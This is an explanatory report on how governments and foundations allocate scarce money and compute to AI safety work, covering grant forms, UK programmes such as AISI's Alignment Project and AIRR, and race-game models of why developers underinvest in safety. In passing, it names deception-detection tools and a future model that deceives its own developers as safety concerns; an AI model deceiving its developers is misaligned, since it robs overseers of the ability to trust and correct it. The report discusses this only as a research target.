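# How to allocate limited public money and compute to safety-focused AI developers

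## What is being allocated, who gives it and who receives it?

Governments and charitable foundations support work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) with fairly small pools of money and computing power. For example, an official who runs a public supercomputer might have one million GPU-hours to give away this year. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so a million is roughly what 114 chips provide running nonstop for a year. Five organisations apply. A university group wants 60,000 hours to study the inner workings of an existing model. A non-profit laboratory wants 300,000 to find out whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. A government institute wants 200,000 to test for dangerous abilities. A young company wants 800,000 to train a new model that it says will be easier for people to control. One of the world's largest AI companies wants 500,000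 for its own safety team.

Together they ask for 1.86 million hours, and all five say that they work on safety. The example is invented, but real officials also have no direct way to measure how much an hour of compute improves safety, even though they can count the hours exactly.

### Compute, safety and capability

Compute is the processing power that people use to train, run and study AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running a model means giving it questions or tasks after training.

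Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, but it also includes tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research, gives grants for alignment work. Its February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes the aim of alignment research as making AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still able to oversee it.

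Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, but its results can go beyond that purpose. Suppose a safety team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more faithfully. The model becomes less likely to do something its operators did not want, but it also becomes a better product, so its maker can sell more of it. Capability spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work. The official will see it most clearly in the young company's application, since the company cannot build a controllable model without building a model.

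### Cash, machine time and credits

Support comes in four forms. Cash is the most flexible, because a recipient can use it to pay people or to rent chips at the market price. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, for applicants to AISI's grant programme, lists salaries, operations and research expenses as costs a grant can cover. Because recipients can spend cash in many ways, the funder has to trust the budget in the application or check the spending afterwards.

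The official's million hours are time on a public supercomputer. The recipient can use its physical chips to train a small model from scratch, look inside a model while it runs, or retrain one whose weights are public (weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves). *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses "public compute" for policies that spend public funds to give particular groups access to compute. Some states own and run the machines. Others hand out vouchers or pay private firms to provide the machines, and some Chinese cities cover 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of compute for AI start-ups and researchers.

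Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, and heard that most researchers and start-ups need a small cluster of chips for development work, often with better software and support than they now get. AI projects also tend to want access on demand, whereas users of a shared supercomputer have to bid for time. These are interviewees' impressions from early in a research project and aren't backed by usage data, but they suggest that an official could meet many requests with modest hardware.

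Cloud credits are prepaid time in a commercial data centre. Recipients can do much the same work as on a supercomputer and can usually start sooner, but the state owns no machine when the credits run out. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund AISI's grant programme, lists up to £5m in credits from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

Model credits are prepaid use of a company's finished AI model over the internet. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the largest recent example, in which OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, will provide up to £200m in credits to a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The laboratory also receives £100m of public money. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a company normally values credits at the price it charges customers, which is presumably more than it costs to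 serve the model. A recipient can use credits to test a model for bad behaviour thousands of times, or to use it as a research assistant. Recipients do not normally get the model's weights, so credits would be of little use to the university group in the official's pile, which wants to study a model from the inside.

One award can mix these forms. AISI, for example, puts together a package for each project that may include cash, compute credits and advice from expert researchers.

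### Givers and recipients

The givers are governments, philanthropic funders and, increasingly, AI companies, and they often pool their money. AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, had about £27m to spend in February 2026. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the UK's science ministry, DSIT, put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft and government bodies from Canada and Australia are also in the coalition. A company whose models are a main subject of safety research is therefore helping to pay for that research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's own statement that its grant has no influence on which projects AISI selects.

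Frontier developers, one group of possible recipients, train some of the world's most capable AI models. They have far more chips and money than any public pool, and they can use their newest models before anyone else. In the statement Business Today reported, OpenAI argued that these companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, and that outside teams are needed for ideas that don't fit any single company's plans.

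Startups founded to work on AI safety hope to make money by selling tools for testing and controlling AI or by building their own models. They can apply to some of the same funds as academics. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post urging founders to apply to the Alignment Project, mentioned amounts from $100,000 for a company just starting out to one or two million dollars.

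Non-profit laboratories depend on donors. The largest recent case is Resolution, which began work in June 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on how well the laboratory hires and how much compute it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, chief executive of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution will also give a small part of the money to other researchers.

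University groups have traditionally been the main users of public machines, and Davies and Vipra found that they still are. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, reserves half of its resources for researchers based in the EU.

State institutes such as AISI test advanced models, often before release, and do their own research. AISI receives money from the Treasury and awards grants to others. When it asks for compute, it competes with the kinds of groups it funds.

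### Why a government can ration compute

A funder could in principle try to steer AI through any of its inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to control.

Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one group's computation can't run another's at the same time. By contrast, once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and a funder can no longer decide who has it. Compute is also quantifiable. People can count chips and measure their speed, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, whereas talent has no comparable unit. Finally, compute is detectable, at least in bulk, because a large AI supercomputer fills a data centre and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes.

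For an official who owns the machine, the most useful properties of compute are that access can be restricted and quantities can be measured. They let the official promise 60,000 hours to one group and deliver exactly that. Detectability matters when the funder wants to know what other chips an applicant has, and so whether it needs public ones. Sastry and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips and cannot raise output quickly, which helps explain why public buyers have trouble getting enough.

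The official cannot learn from any of this what a recipient does with its hours. A data centre operator knows how much compute each customer uses, but a chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions. Sastry and colleagues warn that crude attempts to infer the purpose from those instructions could be useless and could badly damage privacy. So a funder can measure to the hour how much compute it gives, but has to find out by other means whether the work was safety research.

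The paper argues for subsidised access partly on the grounds that markets undersupply public goods, including much safety research, because those who pay for them cannot keep the benefits to themselves. Academic and non-profit projects also have to bid for scarce chips against much richer companies. Some researchers expect a "safety tax" as well, meaning that a safe system may cost much more to build than one prone to accidents. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers use compute to speed up risk-reducing technologies, so that these arrive before the dangers they protect against. They think support for particular technologies may do more than cheap compute for everyone outside the big companies.

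As chips and algorithms improve, any given level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach, and eventually people can reach it on hardware that no government monitors. One defence is to use the largest computers early to develop protections against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

There are objections, several of them raised in the paper itself. Many economists see good theoretical reasons to give cash instead of goods, though their debate is mostly about redistribution to people in need. Compute is also wasted on a group that lacks the staff to use it. Sastry and colleagues expect the great majority of academic and non-profit users to do socially useful work with subsidised compute. But they conclude that these users need oversight like anyone else, because badly supervised grants to non-profit bodies in other fields have paid for research that was unethical or far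 too risky. Davies and Vipra worry about what they call value capture, where large private companies may end up with most of the benefit of public machines because the industry is so concentrated.

The paper's account of why compute can be rationed is based on plain physical facts. Its case for subsidies is an argument from principle, with no measurement of whether any subsidy has made AI safer. Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the nineteen did not all agree on which of the policies it describes would be desirable.

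### The size of the pools

Public and philanthropic money for safety has grown in 2026. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120m for AISI ($161m, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but did not say how many years it has to cover. Industry sums are much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have disclosed to investors, which now goes largely into data centres and chips. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its stock-market filing, summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI publishes no such accounts, so its figure is the sum of three quarterly numbers from press reports, collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026).

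| Item | Amount | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, whole fund | £27m (about $36m) | February 2026 | AISI |
| Additional money for AISI | £120m (about $161m) | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | up to $160m | July 2026 | Resolution |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720bn to $740bn | October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
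| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | November 2026 | Financial Express |
| OpenAI's revenue, January to September 2026 | about $22.4bn | November 2026 | Asianet Newsable |

The four companies plan to spend an average of more than $80m an hour over the year. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's entire funding in under half an hour, and of AISI's additional money in about two hours.

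The comparison is rough. The four companies build data centres for all their customers, and only part of that capacity trains or runs frontier models. The table also leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. The two revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of some sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share. Correcting for these problems might change the ratios by a factor of several, but the gap would still be very large.

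It is probably widening, too. Fitzgerald found that the four companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30bn at the start of 2026 to $105bn in August. Anthropic alone has signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9bn, nearly all for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). With budgets like these, the largest company in the official's pile could do little more with an extra 500,000 GPU-hours, while the university group might be unable to run its experiment without 60,000.

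## Why do AI developers underinvest in safety together?

The largest AI companies could easily pay for all the safety research that public funds now support. Governments still have to fund it, partly because a company gets back only part of the benefit of its safety work and may fall behind rivals while doing it. Shared underinvestment means that every developer spends less on safety than all of them would prefer, because each responds to the others.

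Three causes contribute to developers' collective underinvestment in safety: harm falls on outsiders, rivals can use safety findings for free, and slower developers lose out to competitors. Officials need to tell these causes apart because a grant for open research addresses the problem of rivals using findings for free, but may do nothing about the pressure to move quickly.

### Outsiders, free findings and rivals

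When a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party imposes on another. A developer that considers only its own finances will stop adding precautions once the next pound spent saves it less than a pound, even if that pound would save the public ten pounds.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out what would lead a developer without rivals to release a model at the right time for society. The developer weighs its profit against the damages it might have to pay. The right time for society also depends on the benefit customers get beyond the price and the harm for which victims aren't compensated. The developer's choice matches society's interest only if the ratio of uncompensated harm to damages equals the ratio of customers' extra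 benefit to profit. Suppose a model makes £10m in profit and gives customers £20m of benefit beyond what they pay. Uncompensated harm should then also be twice the damages, which means the developer should pay for a third of any harm. If courts make it pay for only a tenth, it will tend to release too early. If they make it pay for everything, it will tend to wait too long.

Safety findings can also benefit developers that didn't pay for them. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs £10m to develop and would save each of five developers £3m. Together they would gain £5m by paying for it, but any one of them would lose £7m by paying alone. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI companies are in roughly this position, because safety research has high upfront costs and much of the benefit spills over to others. A company could keep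 its findings secret, but then its rivals' systems would stay more dangerous than they need to be. Funders can also underinvest when each waits for another to pay.

Developers sometimes wait too long to release a model because they can learn from a rival's release. In the analysis by Choi and colleagues, a developer can learn whether its technology is safe by watching what happens when a rival releases something similar. If tests before release are not very informative, each developer may wait for the other to go first, and fewer AI models come out early than the two would choose if they planned together.

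Competition would still discourage safety work even if a developer paid for all the harm it caused and kept all its findings to itself. A developer can't use the same chips and engineers for safety and for its next product at the same time, and if it releases that product late, it may lose customers to a competitor that took fewer precautions.

### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this competition as a simple game in which two developers each choose to play safe or unsafe in every one of many rounds. Safe play costs c, while unsafe play costs nothing and is s times faster. The market pays a benefit b each round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. If both move at the same speed, each gets half of b. If only one plays unsafe, it gets s/(s+1) of b and its rival gets 1/(s+1).

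Unsafe play also risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The original game applies this risk to the whole race, but a single round is enough to show the problem. Let c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and the chance of disaster be 55 per cent, so an unsafe developer keeps 45 per cent of its earnings on average. The table leaves out the chance, included in the original game, that someone discovers the unsafe play.

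| Developer | Rival | Formula | Payoff before disaster risk | Payoff after disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s+1) | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 | 0.9 |

If the rival plays safe, a developer earns 1.08 by playing unsafe and 1 by playing safe. If the rival plays unsafe, the developer earns 0.9 by playing unsafe and 0.6 by playing safe. Playing unsafe earns more in both cases, so both developers do it and earn 0.9 each, although each would have earned 1 if both had played safe.

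In a single round, this trap arises only when the chance of disaster is between 50 and about 58 per cent. At 40 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each and would not gain if both played safe, though the public might. At 60 per cent, a developer facing a safe rival does better by playing safe too, but one facing an unsafe rival still does better by playing unsafe.

A large prize for finishing first creates the trap across a much wider range of risk levels. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, which a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one. At the same 55 per cent risk, their formulas give two safe developers an average of 51 each per round and two unsafe developers about 35 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival gets about 69 per round, and the safe rival gets 0.6.

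When the prize is this large, the outcome depends almost entirely on the speed advantage and the risk. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times sooner, but each keeps its share only if it avoids disaster. They would therefore both be better off playing safe when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. To find out what developers would actually do, Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safe play spreads only when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is the point where it does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. These two thresholds separate three regions. For s = 1.5 they are:

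| Region | Chance of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Should a government step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | above 78% | Safe | Safe | No |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Innovation | below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |

Intervention is needed only in the dilemma region. Developers in the compliance region are already careful, and in the innovation region Han and colleagues expect the progress lost to rules to outweigh the rules' benefits.

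That advice needs some care because the third column counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt the public, safe play would be the better choice at some risks below 33 per cent, and part of the innovation region would also need intervention. With more than two developers, the dilemma region grows because at least one of them is more likely to play unsafe and win. When the prize is very far off, developers mostly play safe, and the model implies that some of them should be encouraged to take more risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes later work that adds penalties and voluntary commitments to the game. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies safety investment in markets where companies build on each other's AI. Both lines of work are relevant to deciding whether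 to pay for safe conduct.

### Older and newer models of the race

Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as ability minus safety level, wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

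If nobody knows how able any team is, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. At that level, cutting safety slightly further would improve a team's chance of winning by just enough to offset the greater chance of disaster if it wins. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. But if two fully hostile teams learn how able they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

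*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is a recent model of this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it can also make AGI safer, but beyond a certain number of companies it makes AGI more dangerous. If the model is right, a funder that supports developers in a crowded field could therefore do harm.

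Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of this underinvestment comes from the contest to be first and how much from harm to other developers. In Gan's scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that serves all three, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. When Gan removes the contest first and the harm to other developers second, removing the contest closes more than nine tenths of this gap. The contest's share falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over both orders of removal, and to 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75.

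These percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the developers put half their compute into capability research, which attributes to the contest everything that the rest of the model can't explain. A funder may learn more from the model's finding that forcing all the developers to raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because they go on racing.

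### How underspending spreads

A catastrophe would hurt every developer, including the careful ones, which weakens the reward for caution. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each developer £100bn and one of them runs a 10 per cent risk of causing it. A careful rival then faces an expected loss of £10bn that it can't reduce by being more careful itself.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda uses this logic to explain why companies in their model may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result for a race between states, in which the harm from a shared disaster does not affect the states' decisions.

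A developer is also more likely to spend little on safety when another developer does. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. One team cuts its precautions slightly to get ahead, the others respond, and the cuts continue until no team can gain by cutting further.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behaviour in people. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players whose rival had just chosen unsafe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe themselves. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

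The researchers found the response to rivals after the experiment, in an exploratory analysis of data from 338 people. They had predicted that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. The response to rivals fits the race models, but someone needs to repeat the experiment, and a company with a board and lawyers may not behave like an individual participant.

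There are hints of the same process in the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This makes it easier for a company to justify a risky release after another company has made one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that pausing wouldn't help if rivals carried on. His argument is close to the reasoning in the race game, although a company's account of its own decision is weak evidence of the cause.

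Caution might spread among developers, as carelessness can. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by believably committing to go slowly itself. Gan is less hopeful, because in his model rivals slow down only partly in response, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

### Could developers agree to keep safety low?

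Developers could also coordinate to hold down safety spending, either by open agreement or through an unspoken understanding that nobody will raise the standard.

In the race game, two developers don't need an agreement to play unsafe, because whenever both gain from unsafe play, each already prefers it. In the dilemma region, they need an agreement to play safe. Choi and colleagues get a similar result for the timing of releases. Two developers maximising their joint profit would sometimes hold back a model that competition makes them rush out. Joint profit still leaves out most of the harm to the public, so even developers that cooperated could take too many risks.

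If customers choose the safer product, each developer has a reason to outspend the other on safety, and both would save money by agreeing to limit that spending. Collusion is therefore a greater danger for the kinds of safety that customers can see and will pay for than for protection against catastrophes.

There seems to be no documented case of AI developers agreeing to keep safety spending low. This is only mildly reassuring, because Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders can see little of how companies manage risk in practice. An unspoken understanding would be even harder to prove than an explicit agreement. For example, companies that compare their models with existing ones might be following each other's lead, or they might honestly believe that holding back one more similar model would achieve little.

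The best-known public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits its signatories to safety controls and audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. He expects it could lower risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

### Reputation, customers and liability

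The case against all these models is that markets already reward safety. A company whose coding assistant deletes a customer's files may lose that customer and face a claim for damages, and bad publicity can drive away others. Trout finds that market pressure and liability work together for ordinary accidents like this, which gives developers good reason to spend on reliability without a grant.

Trout thinks commercial incentives for safety work much less well for catastrophes. The victims may not be customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer has £50bn and causes £500bn of harm, the last £450bn costs it nothing. Companies also share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could turn the public against the whole industry, including careful companies.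 Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the limit on what a company can pay exists regardless. An official who accepts the argument would spend public money on catastrophic risks before reliability, which customers already pay for.

Another objection is that the race may not be worth winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and that racing makes catastrophe more likely. If so, cooperation would be in everyone's own interest. If developers believed this, the prize in the race game would shrink, and so would the pressure to cut safety. But each developer would also need to believe that its rivals agreed, since a developer that expects its rivals to race may still prefer to join in.

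Developers put some effort into safety. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these efforts are voluntary, and the plans differ in which risks they cover and what triggers action. They conclude that evidence on how well such practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. Without those data, nobody can say how much reputation, customers and liability have reduced underinvestment in safety.

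## What do current programmes fund, and how do they choose?

Several British schemes could support safety work that AI developers leave undone, but they choose recipients differently. AISI's main grant fund pays only for research on making AI systems safe. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's public supercomputers for AI, is open to many kinds of project. In its largest 2026 calls, the main criterion was what applicants could do for science or British industry.

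### AISI's Alignment Project

First-round awards from the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project ranged from £50,000 to £1m, according to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*. The fund's private backers may also invest in start-ups that want to sell alignment tools. Applicants had to pass AISI's background checks but could be based anywhere in the world, and the list of those eligible included researchers at universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams, but not large companies.

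The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a selection process in two stages. Applicants first sent in a short form, called an expression of interest. They had six weeks to do this in the summer of 2025, and AISI gave itself one week to reply. It assessed the forms on five criteria:

| Criterion | What an applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims, preferably in one of AISI's priority research areas |
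| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods that suit the timetable and budget |
| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond small improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Concrete results that developers, policymakers or others could use |
| Team and resources | Relevant experience and a reasonable budget |

Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors judged the applications, so that a sponsor's enthusiasm for a project didn't decide whether it was funded.

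None of the five criteria covers whether the team could do the work without the grant, or whether the results would also help people build more capable models. The innovation criterion probably also disadvantages researchers who want to repeat earlier experiments, even though a young field needs people to check its findings.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects, which DSIT says are in eight countries. At most 7.5 per cent of all applicants succeeded, compared with nearly 60 per cent of those shortlisted. If the whole £27m went to these projects, the average award was about £450,000. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18m more. Some of them presumably failed on quality, so £18m probably overstates the cost of funding the good proposals that AISI rejected at the last stage.

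AISI funds projects under a broad definition of alignment research. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of rules and incentives to study how people could govern AI systems, including what happens when developers build a system to deliberately forget things. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

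Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. They hope to make the results of training easier to predict, which might help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change to the model can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, any developer could use the change to build more capable models. The project may still be well worth funding, but AISI's criteria gave reviewers no obvious place to weigh this clear risk of capability spillover.

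Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of its grantees. A fund like this needs clear rules about when an adviser must step aside, because in such a small field it can hardly avoid advisers with links to applicants. Bengio's two roles are not evidence that he influenced the award to LawZero.

AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A group that spends £40,000 a month must find the first £40,000 itself, which is harder for a new non-profit than for a university. In exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance. Each team also submits a final report, which AISI compares with the outcomes agreed at the start. These checks protect the public against teams that take the money and do little. They are less useful for showing whether a completed project made any AI system safer. AISI announced the awards only in February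 2026, so it is too early to expect much evidence on that.

At the time of that announcement, AISI and DSIT promised a second round in the summer of 2026. AISI has since written on the fund's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason. It expects to run more academic grant programmes. If those are open only to academics, start-ups and independent researchers will have lost one of the few public funds open to them. Teams that hoped to apply again with a better proposal will also find it harder to plan.

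### Smaller grants for safety

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run other grant schemes with narrower terms. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities, research bodies and non-profits, but not to start-ups. Applicants must propose research that would not otherwise happen. The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this test of additionality, meaning the extra safety work that a grant brings about. Applicants have a reason to claim that they need the money, so the requirement will only help if AISI checks their answers.

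Another scheme funds work to protect society from AI failures and misuse. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 20 projects seed grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4m in total (*Strengthening AI Resilience*). These projects aim to protect systems such as hospitals, financial markets and transport as organisations start to use AI in them. They might reduce harm even if nobody finds a way to make AI models themselves more reliable.

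The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has a more mathematical programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that work on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, which means proving that a system will behave as its designers specified. A proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow, not only those that someone has tested. It is hard, however, to write a specification that captures what people want, and to prove anything useful about systems as large as modern AI models. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project, where it supports a much wider range of methods.

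### Supercomputer time for start-ups

Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies, gives some start-ups time on AIRR. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued this access at about £20m a year when it opened. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists six areas of interest: efficient computing, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, and technology with civilian and military uses.

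Sovereign AI assesses applicants on four criteria:

- how much the company would add to the UK's strategic capabilities;
- whether it has a convincing way to grow;
- the technical quality and ambition of its research;
- whether it needs a large amount of compute.

Trust and assurance is therefore an accepted subject, but safety is not one of the criteria. A start-up that designs drugs with AI and one that builds tools to detect deception in AI models can both apply. The second might prevent more harm, but it gets no direct credit for that and has to beat the first on national importance, growth, technical quality and need for compute. The compute criterion could even count against it, because testing a model often takes less compute than training one.

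Competition for the machines is intense. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, an average of about 335,000 hours each. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* reports that AIRR's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. Running nonstop, they would deliver almost 48 million GPU-hours a year. The start-ups therefore asked for about 40 per cent more time than the whole machine could supply in a year, even if it had no other users.

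These requests overstate what the companies need, since applicants have little reason to hold back when asking for free compute. But even a third of what they requested would take up nearly half the machine for a year. Sovereign AI responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute set aside for start-ups, and has since closed the first round. The applicants it highlighted were building frontier models, computing hardware and tools for cybersecurity, drug discovery and science. Cybersecurity is the closest of these to safety research, but it involves protecting computer networks rather than making AI models behave as intended.

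An earlier pilot, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, tried to screen out groups that could not make good use of the machine. An independent panel of AI researchers judged applicants partly on evidence that a lack of compute, not expertise, was holding them back. Applicants also had to show experience of frontier AI research on GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. This requirement reduces the risk of wasted GPU hours, but favours groups that have already found compute elsewhere.

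Start-ups with a safety product may have a better chance with Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, which has up to £180m for government contracts. One of its first four challenges covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The government wants a way for an organisation's head of information security to judge the risk of using a particular agent for a particular job. Companies can also propose monitoring and controls that make agents less risky. They keep the rights to what they develop, but Sovereign AI prefers products that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

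The agent challenge pays for a defined safety product, so a company can win without needing much compute. It mainly aims to make agents secure and reliable enough for organisations to use. Trout's work on liability suggests that private customers already have good reasons to pay for that. Little in the challenge would suit a company working on less immediate dangers, such as a future model that deceives its own developers.

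### Supercomputer time for researchers

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, manages the other ways to use AIRR. They provide machine time and no cash. The smaller routes let people try out a supercomputer, and the larger ones support full research projects:

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Intended users | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
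| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | New users and researchers testing their software | none |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies developing products | none |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Larger teams and partnerships | January 2026 |
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Researchers and developers in priority fields | July 2026 |

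For Rapid Access, one of the smaller awards, UKRI and ministry officials aim to review applications every week and give successful companies access within two weeks. They check whether a project suits AIRR, whether access would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about compliance. The hours are enough for an early test, but even the Rapid Access limit is only a third of what the university group in the official's pile requested.

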